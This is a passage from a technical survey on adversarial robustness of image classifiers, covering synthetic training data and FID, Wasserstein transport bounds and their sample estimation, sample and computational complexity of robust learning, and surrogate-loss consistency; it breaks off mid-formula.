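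Their results also include a case where FID fails to predict robust accuracy. When EDM generated images unconditionally in 20 steps and a separate classifier labelled them, the images had an FID of 1.96, but training on them gave a robust accuracy of only 62.45%. The class-conditional images made in 10 steps had a worse FID but gave higher robust accuracy. The labels are a likely reason, since FID, like ARC, is computed without them.

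Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, turned the relation into a formula. For a network with N parameters trained on n synthetic images, they model the loss under attack as

A/N^α + B·(1 + FID)^ζ / n^β + E·(1 + FID)^η,

where the other letters are fitted constants. A higher FID makes each additional image less useful and raises the loss that remains however many images there are. They fitted the formula to four synthetic data sets, and it predicted the loss on two others, with FIDs of 1.76 and 14.26. It fitted poorly when they included a seventh set with an FID of 35.54, which needed a more complicated formula. Five of the seven sets came from EDM with different numbers of steps, and the other two from closely related models. This is good evidence that FID ranks data within one family of generators,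 but it does not test the comparison between families on which FID failed in 2021.

Guided by these formulas, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 million training samples, and 71.7% with synthetic images alone. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited data at an FID of 0. Three members of the team also classified the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and from their answers the team estimated human accuracy at about 90% over the whole attacked test set. Some attacked images no longer showed the labelled object, and bringing synthetic data closer to real data cannot remove the errors this causes.

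### Does distance still predict the gain?

ARC may have little room left to distinguish better generators. DDPM already scored 0.06, so a better diffusion model can lower the score by at most 0.06, while the gap between DDPM and the worst GAN was 1.49. Yet the change from DDPM to EDM coincided with a gain of more than 4 points in robust accuracy. To rank current generators, ARC would have to resolve very small differences between discriminators at budgets well below one pixel level.

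Some recent gains in robust accuracy came without any change in the distance between synthetic and real data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) kept the same 50 million EDM images but trained the classifier's internal features to resemble those of the diffusion model. This raised a vision transformer's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.31% to 72.03%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, adding four million synthetic images raised another network's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%, and matching the features raised it to 56.42%. Huang and colleagues suspect that image quality is not the main reason synthetic data works. They point to earlier evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, an advantage that distance from real data does not measure.

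Moving synthetic data away from real data can even improve robustness. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) repaints synthetic images in the style of other pictures, which makes their FID much worse. Networks trained only on synthetic images for TinyImageNet were most robust when every image had been repainted. These tests used corruptions such as noise and blur instead of an attacker, so the result may not carry over to adversarial training.

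A small distance is still a useful guarantee, especially for classifiers trained against attacks. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost always wrong on real data, even when the two distributions are arbitrarily close in W1. They built such a classifier by training on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. Its error was at most 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training on synthetic images alone produced nothing similar across 90 network designs, whose errors on synthetic and real images rose and fell together.

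Robust training rules out such classifiers if the distance is small enough. If the conditional Wasserstein distance is 0.05, the bound for a fixed budget limits a classifier that is right on only 0.75% of real images to a robust accuracy of about 11% on synthetic images at a budget of 0.5. Testing the classifier under attack on synthetic data alone would therefore be enough to detect it.

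## Estimating the transport quantities from samples

These bounds involve distances and optimal errors for whole distributions, but in practice we only have samples. The simplest approach is to compute each quantity on the sample, which gives a plug-in estimate. On average, this estimate is too high for the conditional Wasserstein distance and too low for the optimal robust error. Both biases are conservative, since we use the distance as an upper limit and the optimal error as a lower limit. For images, however, the biases can be so large that the estimates provide very little information.

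### How slowly the distance estimate improves

Suppose a generator is perfect, so that the real and synthetic images of a class have the same distribution and the true W1 distance is 0. We draw n images of each kind and compute W1 between the two samples. Every synthetic image must be matched to a real image, so the estimate is at least the average distance from a synthetic image to the nearest real one.

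In high dimensions, this average shrinks very slowly. Suppose the distribution is uniform on the d-dimensional unit cube. Balls of radius r around the n real images have total volume proportional to n·r^d. If r is much smaller than n^(−1/d), the balls fill little of the cube and most synthetic images lie outside them. The estimate is therefore at least of order n^(−1/d), even though the true distance is 0.

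For distributions on the unit cube with d ≥ 3, *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves that the average error is at most of this order. The proof constructs a plan between a sample and its distribution by dividing the cube into smaller and smaller cubes. It pairs as much mass as possible inside each of the smallest cubes, then pairs the remainder inside cubes twice as wide, and so on. Mass that stays inside a cube of side s moves at most s√d. In one dimension, the widest cubes contribute most of the cost, and the error is of order n^(−1/2). In three or more dimensions, the smallest cubes contribute most, because most of them are empty once they outnumber the sample points. By the triangle inequality, the error of the plug-in estimate is at most the sum of the distances between each sample and its own distribution.

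For same-label transport, n is the number of images of one class in whichever sample has fewer of them. The table leaves out constant factors and uses 5,000 images, the size of one class in the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Dimension | Error with 5,000 images, relative to one image | Increase in sample size that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 4 times |
| 13 | 0.52 | 8,192 times |
| 26 | 0.72 | 67 million times |
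| 43 | 0.82 | 8.8 trillion times |
| 3,072 | 0.997 | 2^3072 times |

Kim and Kwon explain that, for a distribution with bounded support, the error from n samples is at most of order n^(−1/k) for any k greater than both 2 and the distribution's upper Wasserstein dimension, a kind of fractal dimension. At this rate, halving the error takes 2^k times as many samples. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, and 2^3072 has 925 digits, but real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* cites estimates of this intrinsic dimension of about 13 for MNIST, 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. Even with k = 26, halving the error for one CIFAR-10 class, which has 5,000 training images, would take about 336 billion images.

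*On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric* (2019) proves that no estimator of W1 can reduce the worst-case error by more than a factor of order log n / log log n, so a better estimator would not help much. Assuming more about the distributions can help more. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, show that if the two distributions differ only on a low-dimensional subspace, the dimension of the data no longer determines the convergence rate. But they conjecture that the rate for any estimator fast enough to compute still worsens with the dimension of the data.

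W2 can replace W1 in the bound on average robustness, and it is easier to estimate when the distributions are clearly different. *Statistical optimal transport* gives an error of order n^(−2/d) in that case, so halving the error in dimension 26 takes 8,192 times as many images.

### Correcting the distance estimate

The estimate is too high on average because of Kantorovich duality. W1 is the largest difference between a function's means under the two distributions, among functions whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. The estimate uses whichever of these functions best separates the two samples. Its average is at least the true W1, because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

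The excess can be larger than the distance we want to measure. For each of the seven CIFAR-10 generators that Sehwag and colleagues compared, the average distance from a synthetic image to the nearest real one is at least 8.96, so the plug-in distance is also at least 8.96. A perfect generator would probably score about the same.

Repeating the calculation on new samples does not reveal the problem, because the estimate varies little around its mean. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* gives a bound for data with diameter D. The distance between a sample of n points and its distribution exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²/D²). With 5,000 images, the probability of exceeding the mean by 2% of the diameter is below 2%.

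Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, estimate the excess by drawing a second real sample and computing its distance from the first. They subtract this estimate from the distance between the first real sample and the synthetic one. The result is, on average, no higher than the true distance.

By the triangle inequality, the difference is at most the distance between the second real sample and the synthetic sample. The average difference does not depend on how these two samples are related, provided that both are independent of the first real sample. We can therefore assume that their images are drawn in pairs from the optimal transport plan. The expected value of the mean distance between the paired images is then the true W1.

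This lower bound can show that a generator is far from the real data, but guaranteeing robustness requires an upper bound. Papp and Sherlock also prove an upper bound for squared W2, which subtracts the squared distance between two synthetic samples. Their proof assumes that the optimal map from real to synthetic images never moves two images further apart. They call this assumption strong and expect that people will rarely be able to verify it, although their experiments suggest it is not always necessary.

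Outliers are a separate problem because even a tiny share of them can change a Wasserstein distance by any amount, as Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2024) note in *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*. They instead use partial transport, which leaves a share ρ of the mass unpaired. A standard solver can compute it if we add a dummy point that absorbs this share at zero transport cost. The result no longer bounds average robustness, but it still bounds the drop in robust accuracy at a fixed attack budget. This drop is at most ρ + W/δ, where W is the transport cost of the remaining mass and δ is the slack in the budget. Nietert and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar convergence rates for partial and ordinary transport, so leaving out outliers does not remove the difficulty with high dimensions.

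### Why the optimal error of a sample is too low

For any fixed classifier, the robust error on a random sample is, on average, its true robust error. The optimal error of the sample is at most the sample error of that classifier, so its average is at most the classifier's true error. This holds for every classifier, and therefore

E[ optimal robust error of the sample ] ≤ optimal robust error of the distribution.

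In other words, the expected minimum is at most the minimum expectation. For example, suppose 90% of inputs are cats and 10% are dogs, all at the same point. The optimal robust error is 10%. A sample of two inputs contains one of each with probability 18%, in which case its optimal error is 50%. Otherwise its optimal error is 0, so the average is 9%.

More data reduces the gap. If we leave out each point of a sample in turn and average the optimal errors, the result is at most the optimal error of the full sample, because each smaller sample can have its own best classifier. The expected optimal error therefore never falls as the sample grows, but it can stay near zero until the sample is very large. Suppose there are a million possible images, all too far apart to confuse with one another, and each is equally likely to be labeled "cat" or "dog". The optimal robust error is 50%. A sample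 of 100 images shows a conflict only if the same image appears with both labels. With probability above 99.7%, no image does, and the computed optimum is zero.

As the two-input sample shows, a sample can have a higher optimal error than the distribution. We can allow for this with McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the probability that a quantity is far above its mean when no single data point affects it much. Replacing one of n points changes the sample's optimal error by at most 1/n, so the error exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). With 10,000 independent images, subtracting 1.2 percentage points from the sample's optimal error gives a lower bound on the true optimum with 95% confidence. For the 4,000 images that Bhagoji and colleagues used in each experiment, we would subtract 1.9 points. The bound holds for a hard budget, any number of classes and any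 dimension.

### Jumps under a hard budget

An upper limit is harder to get, partly because the optimal error can change abruptly when the data change only slightly. Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally likely inputs of different classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The attacker has budget 1 in the ℓ1 distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical distances. The attacker can therefore move all three inputs to the origin, which makes the optimal error 2/3.

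If the third input moves left by any amount, however small, it is more than 2 away from both of the others, and the attacker can no longer merge it with either. The first two inputs are exactly 2 apart, so the attacker can still merge them, and the optimal risk drops to 1/3. The optimal classifier also changes abruptly. At the origin, it must give each class probability 1/3 before the shift and the third class probability 0 after it.

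Kim and Kwon note that a distribution very close to the original can have a much lower optimal risk, but not a much higher one. Because of such drops, a sample can give the wrong answer however large it is. Suppose the cats lie evenly along a line segment in the plane and the dogs along a parallel segment exactly 2ε above it. Each cat is indistinguishable from the dog directly above it, so the optimal robust error is 50%. In a random sample, however, no dog is directly above a cat, so every cat is more than 2ε from every dog, and the optimal robust error computed from the sample is zero at every sample size.

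A slightly larger budget removes the problem in this example and in general. Suppose a same-label plan pairs all but a share ρ of the sample with the population at distances of at most δ. By the argument for robust accuracy at a fixed budget, the sample optimum at ε is at least the true optimum at ε − δ, minus ρ, and at most the true optimum at ε + δ, plus ρ. Both δ and ρ can shrink to zero as the sample grows, so the sample optimum converges to the true optimum at every budget where the true optimum does not jump. The true optimum never falls as the budget grows, so it has at most countably many jumps. But we do not know where they are, and in high dimensions δ shrinks as slowly as the distance estimates do.

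### Replacing the hard budget with a smooth cost

To avoid the jumps, Kim and Kwon let the attacker move an input any distance r, with a penalty such as (r/ε)^p, where p > 1. As with the penalty on squared distance, moves longer than ε never benefit the attacker, and shorter moves are now penalized too. The optimal penalized risk is therefore at most the optimal robust error at the hard budget ε. As p grows, the penalty becomes more like the hard budget. With ε = 0.5, the penalty for a move of 0.25 is 0.25 if p = 2 and about 0.001 if p = 10.

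For one cat and one dog at distance r, equally likely, the cheapest meeting point is halfway between them, and the optimal penalized risk is

½·max{ 0, 1 − 2·(r/2ε)^p }.

This falls continuously from 1/2 to 0 as r grows, instead of dropping abruptly just beyond r = 2ε.

The theorems cover any cost that depends only on the displacement, is continuous, symmetric and strictly convex, grows faster than distance, and meets a technical condition on its shape. These costs include powers of the Euclidean distance but not powers of the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distances, which are not strictly convex. The theorems therefore exclude the ℓ∞ attacker, the most common one on images, even after smoothing.

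Under these conditions, Kim and Kwon bound the excess risk of the classifier that is optimal for the sample. This is its penalized risk on the true distribution minus the lowest possible penalized risk:

excess risk ≤ 2·max{2, L}·W1(sample, population).

Here L depends only on the cost. In W1, changing a label has a cost of 1, because the label shares in a sample rarely match the true ones exactly.

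The proof uses g(x, y), the probability of the correct label that a classifier guarantees for input x, plus the cost of the attack that reduces it to that level. When the cost is smooth, moving x slightly changes the attack's cost only slightly, so g changes by at most L times the distance moved. The means of g over the sample and the population therefore differ by at most max{2, L} times W1. The proof applies this bound once to the sample's optimal classifier and once to the true optimum, which gives the factor of 2. Under a hard budget, g can jump between 0 and 1, so no finite L exists.

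If the data have a finite third moment, the expected excess risk is at most of order n^(−1/2) in one dimension, √(log n / n) in two, and n^(−1/d) in three or more. For data with bounded support, the intrinsic dimension can replace d. The excess risk may fall faster than these rates.

For images, the bound is too loose to be useful. With the cost (r/ε)^p, the smallest valid L is p/ε, which is 4 for p = 2 and ε = 0.5. The bound then drops below 1 only if the sample is within 0.125 of the population. If new CIFAR-10 images are about as far from the training images as the synthetic ones were, that distance is around 9. A larger p approximates the hard budget better but also increases L.

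Convergence is much faster for restricted families of classifiers. For linear classifiers, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that the gap between the sample and population robust risks is at most of order √(d/n).

### Which results give confidence intervals

Kim and Kwon also prove two central limit theorems for the sample optimum. The first shows that, when n is large, the sample optimum is approximately normally distributed around its own expected value, with variance Var[g(x, y)]/n, where g now belongs to the optimal classifier. The dimension mainly affects the bias, which the theorem does not cover, and has no effect on the size of this variation.

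We can therefore use only the lower end of the resulting interval. The expected sample optimum is at most the true penalized optimum, which is at most the optimal robust error at the hard budget. A lower limit for the first is therefore valid for all three. If the optimal penalized risk is 20% and n is 10,000, the standard error is at most 0.4 percentage points. For 95% confidence, we would subtract at most 0.7 points, compared with 1.2 points using McDiarmid's inequality. However, McDiarmid's limit holds at every sample size and applies directly to the hard budget.

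The second theorem describes variation around a true population value, but for data with random noise added to every input before the attack. The noise must have a sufficiently smooth density, as normal noise does, and the tails of the data must not be too heavy. Both ends of the interval are valid for the noisy problem, and the upper end is also valid for the original penalized problem, because adding the same kind of noise to every class cannot lower the optimal risk. The noise raises that risk by at most L times its average length. In 3,072 dimensions, normal noise with standard deviation 0.001 per pixel has an average length of about 0.055, so with L = 4 it raises the optimum by at most 22 percentage points.

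This interval is hard to use. The sample with noise is a continuous distribution, so we cannot find its optimum with a finite matching. Replacing each image with several noisy copies makes the problem finite again but brings back a downward bias. The theorem also doesn't give the n required, which could be enormous in thousands of dimensions.

Both theorems require g to be unique. Suppose all cats and dogs are at the same point and equally likely. A classifier that guesses at random and one that always outputs "cat" are then both optimal, but g has variance 0 for the first and 1/4 for the second. The best error on a sample is the share of the rarer class, which is never above 1/2, so its variation around 1/2 is one-sided instead of normal.

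For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove that g is unique under the same conditions as the optimal soft classifier. One condition is that the best partial plan leaves some mass unpaired. If the plan pairs all the mass, we can add a constant to g for one class and subtract it from g for the other, which changes the variance. With more than two classes, they show that the optimal attack is unique but have to assume that g is unique too.

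The uniqueness result also requires both classes to have densities, which conflicts with the low intrinsic dimension assumed to get better rates. A distribution with a density has the full dimension of its space, so a distribution of images with intrinsic dimension 26 in a space of 3,072 pixel values has no density. Adding noise gives it one, but the result then applies to the noisy problem.

None of these theorems gives an upper limit on the optimal robust error at a hard budget. The certified error of any classifier on new test images provides one, with an allowance for sampling error, because the optimum cannot be higher than the classifier's true robust error. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 1.0, the optimum could therefore be almost anywhere between the transport bound of zero and the 60% certified error that Dai and colleagues reported.

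The theorems also do not apply to trained networks, because they concern the best of all measurable classifiers under a loss that is linear in the predicted probabilities. Kim and Kwon leave neural networks and losses such as cross-entropy to future work. A confidence interval for one trained network's robust error doesn't require this theory. The error on new test images is an average of independent zeros and ones, so the usual interval for a proportion applies if the attack finds every error within the budget.

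## Judging what the bounds say about learning a robust classifier

For a classifier h trained on a sample Ŝ from a synthetic distribution S, Sehwag and colleagues split average robustness on real data D into three terms:

Rob(h, D) = Rob(h, Ŝ) − [ Rob(h, Ŝ) − Rob(h, S) ] − [ Rob(h, S) − Rob(h, D) ].

The first bracket is the generalization penalty, and the second is the distribution-shift penalty. If average robustness is 1.2 on the training sample, 0.8 on new synthetic inputs and 0.7 on real inputs, the penalties are 0.4 and 0.1.

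Same-label transport limits the distribution-shift penalty to cwd(D, S). This limit is the same for every classifier, so it doesn't help us choose a training method. If we weight the sample to match the label shares in S, the transfer theorem also limits the generalization penalty to cwd(S, Ŝ). But for CIFAR-10 that distance is probably around 9, while many images are less than 1 away from an error, so this limit is too loose to be useful. Kim and Kwon's bound on excess risk is loose for the same reason, so we need a different method to usefully limit the generalization penalty.

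### Can a learning algorithm beat the transfer bound?

The transfer bound is tight for any single classifier, but a learning algorithm returns different classifiers for different samples, and perhaps no single distribution is bad for all of them. Sehwag and colleagues' open question is whether some algorithm satisfies

| E[ Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, S) ] | ≪ cwd(D, S)

for all D and S, where the mean is over training samples from S.

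The question is interesting only for algorithms that return robust classifiers, because without that restriction it has a trivial answer. On a line, for example, an algorithm could ignore its data and label every rational number "cat" and every other number "dog". Every input is then at distance 0 from an error, so average robustness is 0 on every distribution.

If an algorithm returns almost the same classifier for every sample, we can use that classifier to construct a D on which the algorithm loses nearly as much robustness as the bound allows. A randomized algorithm can lose less. Suppose cats are at −1 and dogs at +1 in S. Classifier A labels negative numbers "cat" and all others "dog". Classifier B agrees with A between −1.5 and 1.5 but gives the opposite labels outside that range. The inputs are 1 away from the nearest error under A and 0.5 away under B. If the real inputs are at −0.8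 and 0.8 instead, these distances become 0.8 and 0.7. An algorithm that picks A or B by a coin flip has an expected robustness of 0.75 on both distributions, even though the conditional Wasserstein distance between them is 0.2.

This can help only so much. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the algorithm always returns classifiers that are correct on S. Let W be the W1 distance between cats and dogs in S, and let D be the same as S except that a share p of the cats trade places with a share p of the dogs. The transport cost of this swap is at most pW. Each moved input is now misclassified, so average robustness falls by p·Rob(h, S), which is at least a fraction Rob(h, S)/W of the largest drop the transfer bound allows.

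In the coin-flip example, this fraction is 0.75/2, or 37.5%. On CIFAR-10, images are on average at least 8.2 from the nearest image of another class, and even the most robust networks misclassify many images under attacks of size 0.5. The fraction is then probably below 10%, so for images this argument does not rule out an algorithm that loses far less than the bound.

Odunlami and colleagues study a similar question for ordinary error, assuming that real and synthetic inputs follow the same labelling rule. Their worst-case classifiers perform poorly only where S has no mass, so no test on synthetic data can detect them. They obtain a guarantee by limiting how fast the classifier's score and the true log-odds of the label can change with the input. They then bound the excess error on real data in terms of the probability that a real input lies too far from the synthetic data. Limiting how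 fast the score changes is itself a form of robustness. For example, if a score is 2 at some input and changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, its sign cannot change within a distance of 0.5.

### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Between-class transport shows whether a robust classifier exists. To learn one, we could take the best classifier for the training sample at a larger budget, ε + δ. Suppose a same-label plan pairs all but a share ρ of the sample with the population at distances of at most δ. Applying the slack argument twice gives

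robust error at ε ≤ optimal robust error at ε + 2δ, plus 2ρ.

If the classes are far apart compared with the size of the attack, δ can be large. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10, the computed optimum stays at zero until a budget of about 4.0, so at ε = 0.5 we could take δ up to 1.75. But if new images are around 9 from the training images, almost none are within 1.75 of their partners, and ρ is close to 1.

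Learning theorists get better guarantees by fixing a class of classifiers in advance, such as all linear ones, and comparing the learner with the best of them. These guarantees hold for every data distribution. Without an attack, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, extend this theory to attacks. They replace each classifier with a corrupted version, which returns a special "always wrong" output wherever the attacker can reach both labels. The robust error of the original classifier equals the ordinary error of the corrupted one. The adversarial VC dimension k is the largest number of labelled inputs on which the corrupted classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. Minimizing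 robust error on a sample gets within τ of the best robust error in the class, with probability at least 1 − γ, if the number of examples is at least

C·( k·log(k/τ) + log(1/γ) ) / τ²,

where C is a universal constant.

For linear classifiers in d dimensions, Cullina and colleagues prove that k is d + 1, with or without an attacker whose changes are bounded in an ℓp norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so k is 3,073 in both cases. If the attacker can change one feature without limit, k falls by one, because a robust classifier cannot use that feature. For other classes of classifiers, the attack can make k arbitrarily larger or smaller.

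A larger dimension can make ordinary robust training fail. Such training minimizes robust error over a class of classifiers, so it is a proper learner, meaning one that must return a member of the class. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) construct a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly.

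A simplified version shows the difficulty. It has 3m inputs with the same label, all more than 2ε apart. Each classifier in the class labels all of them correctly but has a hidden error within ε of exactly m of them, and no two classifiers share an error. The data come only from the 2m inputs that one of these classifiers handles robustly. Seeing m examples doesn't determine which of the remaining inputs occur. Whatever classifier the learner picks, on average at least half of its m hidden errors lie near inputs that do occur, so its average robust error is at least 25%.

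The optimal robust error here is zero because only one label occurs, and a learner that can return any classifier achieves it by giving every input that label. Montasser and colleagues prove that such improper learning works for every class with finite VC dimension and every attacker, although the number of examples can be exponential in the VC dimension. Neither result concerns the class of all measurable classifiers, which the transport bound uses and whose VC dimension is usually infinite.

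### How much computation it takes

With two classes, we can compute the best robust classifier for a sample in polynomial time by matching. Efficiently finding a robust classifier that also works on new inputs is harder.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, prove that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one, though the search may take exponential time. They also construct a high-dimensional task with two classes for which a simple linear classifier is easy to learn when there is no attack. The data for this task contain enough information to learn a classifier that is robust even to large perturbations, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn one that is robust even to small perturbations.

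A statistical-query algorithm learns through queries that return approximate averages over the data, such as a classifier's mean loss, and has no access to individual examples. Many common training methods can work this way. Lower bounds in this model count queries, so they do not depend on unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP, and the complexity results of autumn 2026 do not affect them. But the bounds do not cover algorithms that use individual examples directly. For example, learning a parity function takes exponentially many statistical queries but is easy with Gaussian elimination on the examples.

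Later work uses cryptography to cover all efficient algorithms. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a paper called *Adversarial examples from cryptographic pseudo-random generators*. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. No one has proved that these generators exist, and their existence would imply P ≠ NP.

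This assumption still stands after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, which Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation shows that the logic problem 3-SAT takes less than exponential time, but not that it takes only polynomial time, so generators may still be secure against polynomial-time algorithms. No generator can take exponential time to break, however, if a circuit of size proportional to the seed's length computes it, because we can write the search for a seed as a 3-SAT problem of similar size.

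Limits on the attacker's computing power can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs learning problems with classifiers that are robust only against computationally limited attackers. Adversarial examples exist for many inputs, but an efficient attacker is much less likely to find them than an unbounded one. The transport bound assumes that the attacker finds every indistinguishable pair, so a high optimal robust error doesn't prove that an efficient attacker can cause that many errors.

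These constructions show that robust classification can be computationally hard even when the optimal robust error is zero, but they don't show that it is hard for natural images.

### Two normal classes with an unknown mean

In one setting, transport gives the exact error of the best possible learning algorithm. The setting builds on the earlier example of two equally common normal classes with identity covariance, cats with mean μ and dogs with mean −μ. If μ is known, the optimal robust error is Q(α). Bhagoji and colleagues assume instead that the learner has to estimate μ from n labelled examples. Their prior on μ makes its coordinates independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1/m.

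After seeing the examples, the learner's best estimate of μ is μ̂, the sum of the cat inputs minus the sum of the dog inputs, all divided by m + n. As far as the learner knows, a new cat has a normal distribution with mean μ̂ and variance σ² = 1 + 1/(m + n) in each coordinate. A new dog has mean −μ̂ and the same variance. The extra 1/(m + n) comes from the learner's remaining uncertainty about μ.

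A classifier's expected robust error, averaged over this uncertainty, equals its robust error on these two normal distributions. The problem is therefore the same as with a known mean, and no learning rule can do better than

E[ Q( α(μ̂)/σ ) ], where α(μ̂) = min { ‖μ̂ − z‖₂ : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

Over repeated draws of μ and the training sample, each coordinate of μ̂ is normal with mean 0 and variance n/(m(m + n)). The optimal linear classifier for μ̂ reaches the minimum. When an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, this classifier again ignores the coordinates of μ̂ smaller than ε in absolute value.

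Bhagoji and colleagues write the result as the probability that a normal vector falls in a certain set. Their proof sets σ = 1, but Bayes' rule gives the slightly larger value above. This changes the variance by less than 1% when m is 100.

An earlier analysis by Schmidt and colleagues in 2018 gave a lower bound equal to half the probability that the attacker can erase every coordinate of μ̂. The next table compares this bound with the exact minimum for 10,000 features, m = 100 and ε = 0.1, which is the typical size of a coordinate of μ.

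| Training examples | Lowest error without attack | Lowest robust error | Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 50% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 49% | 0.006% |
| 100 | Below one in a billion | 5% | 0% |
| 1,000 | Below one in a billion | 0.02% | 0% |

With ten examples, ordinary classification is nearly perfect, but robust classification is still close to guessing. About nine of the 10,000 coordinates of μ̂ are too large for the attacker to erase. These coordinates make the earlier lower bound almost zero, even though they give very little information about the class of a noisy input. The exact formula accounts for this noise.

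Schmidt and colleagues showed that when m is proportional to √d, for d features, the number of examples needed lies between constant multiples of ε²d/log d and ε²d. Ignoring the constants, these bounds are 11 and 100 in the example. The exact formula closes this gap because it gives the minimum error at every n. Bhagoji and colleagues note that the formula improves most on the earlier bound when m is larger, which makes the class means smaller relative to the noise.

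These results are consistent with those of Cullina and colleagues, who show that an attack leaves the VC dimension of linear classifiers unchanged. Their guarantee covers the worst-case distribution, which takes many examples to learn even without an attack. Without an attack, the normally distributed classes here are much easier to learn than that worst case, and an attack removes much of this advantage.

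More data can also widen the difference between robust and ordinary training on clean inputs. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) train linear classifiers on normally distributed classes, using a linear loss and a cap on each weight. If every feature has mean μ₀ for one class and −μ₀ for the other, with standard deviation σ₀, robust training gives no weight to a feature whose sample mean is smaller than ε. When ε exceeds μ₀, robust training becomes almost certain to drop every feature as the data grows, and ordinary training becomes almost certain to use them all. The gap between the two in loss on unattacked test data therefore grows with every example.

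If ε is below μ₀, the gap eventually shrinks to zero, but it can grow for a long time first. Chen and colleagues prove that it grows at least as long as

n < 2·log( 1/(1 − ε/μ₀) )·(σ₀/μ₀)².

With ε = 0.99·μ₀ and σ₀ = 10·μ₀, the gap grows until there are at least 920 examples. Even so, the lowest expected robust error cannot rise with the number of examples, because a learner can always ignore the extra ones.

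### When minimizing a training loss gives the optimal robust error

Training usually minimizes a smoother surrogate loss φ instead of the error rate. With two classes, a network returns a score f(x), and the classifier outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. The margin is f(x) for a cat and −f(x) for a dog. The loss φ decreases as the margin grows, and robust training minimizes the average of its largest value within ε of each input. The loss is consistent for a data distribution if driving this average to its minimum always drives the robust error to its minimum too.

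Every convex loss that is differentiable at zero with a negative slope is consistent without an attack, but no convex loss is consistent for every distribution under attack. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a counterexample in which cats and dogs have the same uniform distribution on a ball of radius ε, so the optimal robust error is 50%. Suppose a classifier's score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n. As n grows, the loss under attack approaches φ(0), the minimum for a convex loss. But the attacker can move every cat to the centre and every dog away from it, so the robust error is 100% for every n.

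Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a loss is consistent under attack for every distribution exactly when

inf over t of ½·( φ(t) + φ(−t) ) < φ(0).

This means that at a point where both labels are equally likely, a definite guess must have a lower expected loss than a score of zero. Minimizing the loss then pushes scores away from zero, where tiny differences in score decide the label. No convex loss meets this condition, but one that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin goes from 0 to 1, and is flat elsewhere, does.

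Convex losses can still be consistent for a particular distribution. Frank proved in 2024 that if the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attack is also consistent under attack exactly when the optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. This means that for any two optimal classifiers, we can relabel any part of the region where they disagree and still have an optimal classifier.

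By transport duality, the classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack leaves no mass at points where both classes are equally likely. In the counterexample, the classes start out identical, so leaving them in place is an optimal attack, and both classes are equally likely at every point.

When two equally likely classes are normally distributed on a line with equal variances, the optimal robust classifier is unique exactly when the attacker's budget ε is less than half the distance between the means. At larger budgets, the attacker can shift the two classes onto each other. If the means are equal but the variances differ, the optimal robust classifier is unique at every budget. No general test for uniqueness is known, and for some distributions the optimal ordinary classifier is unique but the optimal robust one is not, however small the budget.

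The 2025 paper also measures how quickly robust error approaches its optimum. If the optimal robust error is zero, then

robust error ≤ (average surrogate loss under attack) / φ(0).

This holds because every input the attacker can get misclassified contributes at least φ(0) to the average. For two-class cross-entropy, φ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693, so an average loss of 0.05 under attack guarantees a robust error of at most 7.2%. At common budgets, the computed optimum is zero on CIFAR-10 training images, so a network with a small enough loss under attack must be robust on them. When training fails to produce a robust network on these images, the network's loss is not close to the lowest possible.

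If the optimum is above zero, the bound depends on how uncertain the labels are after an optimal attack. Suppose the probability of "cat" is at least a away from 1/2 at almost every attacked input. Let C*(q) be the lowest expected loss when one label has probability q. If C*(1/2 − a) < φ(0), Frank proves that

excess robust error ≤ 2.62·(excess surrogate loss) / ( φ(0) − C*(1/2 − a) ),

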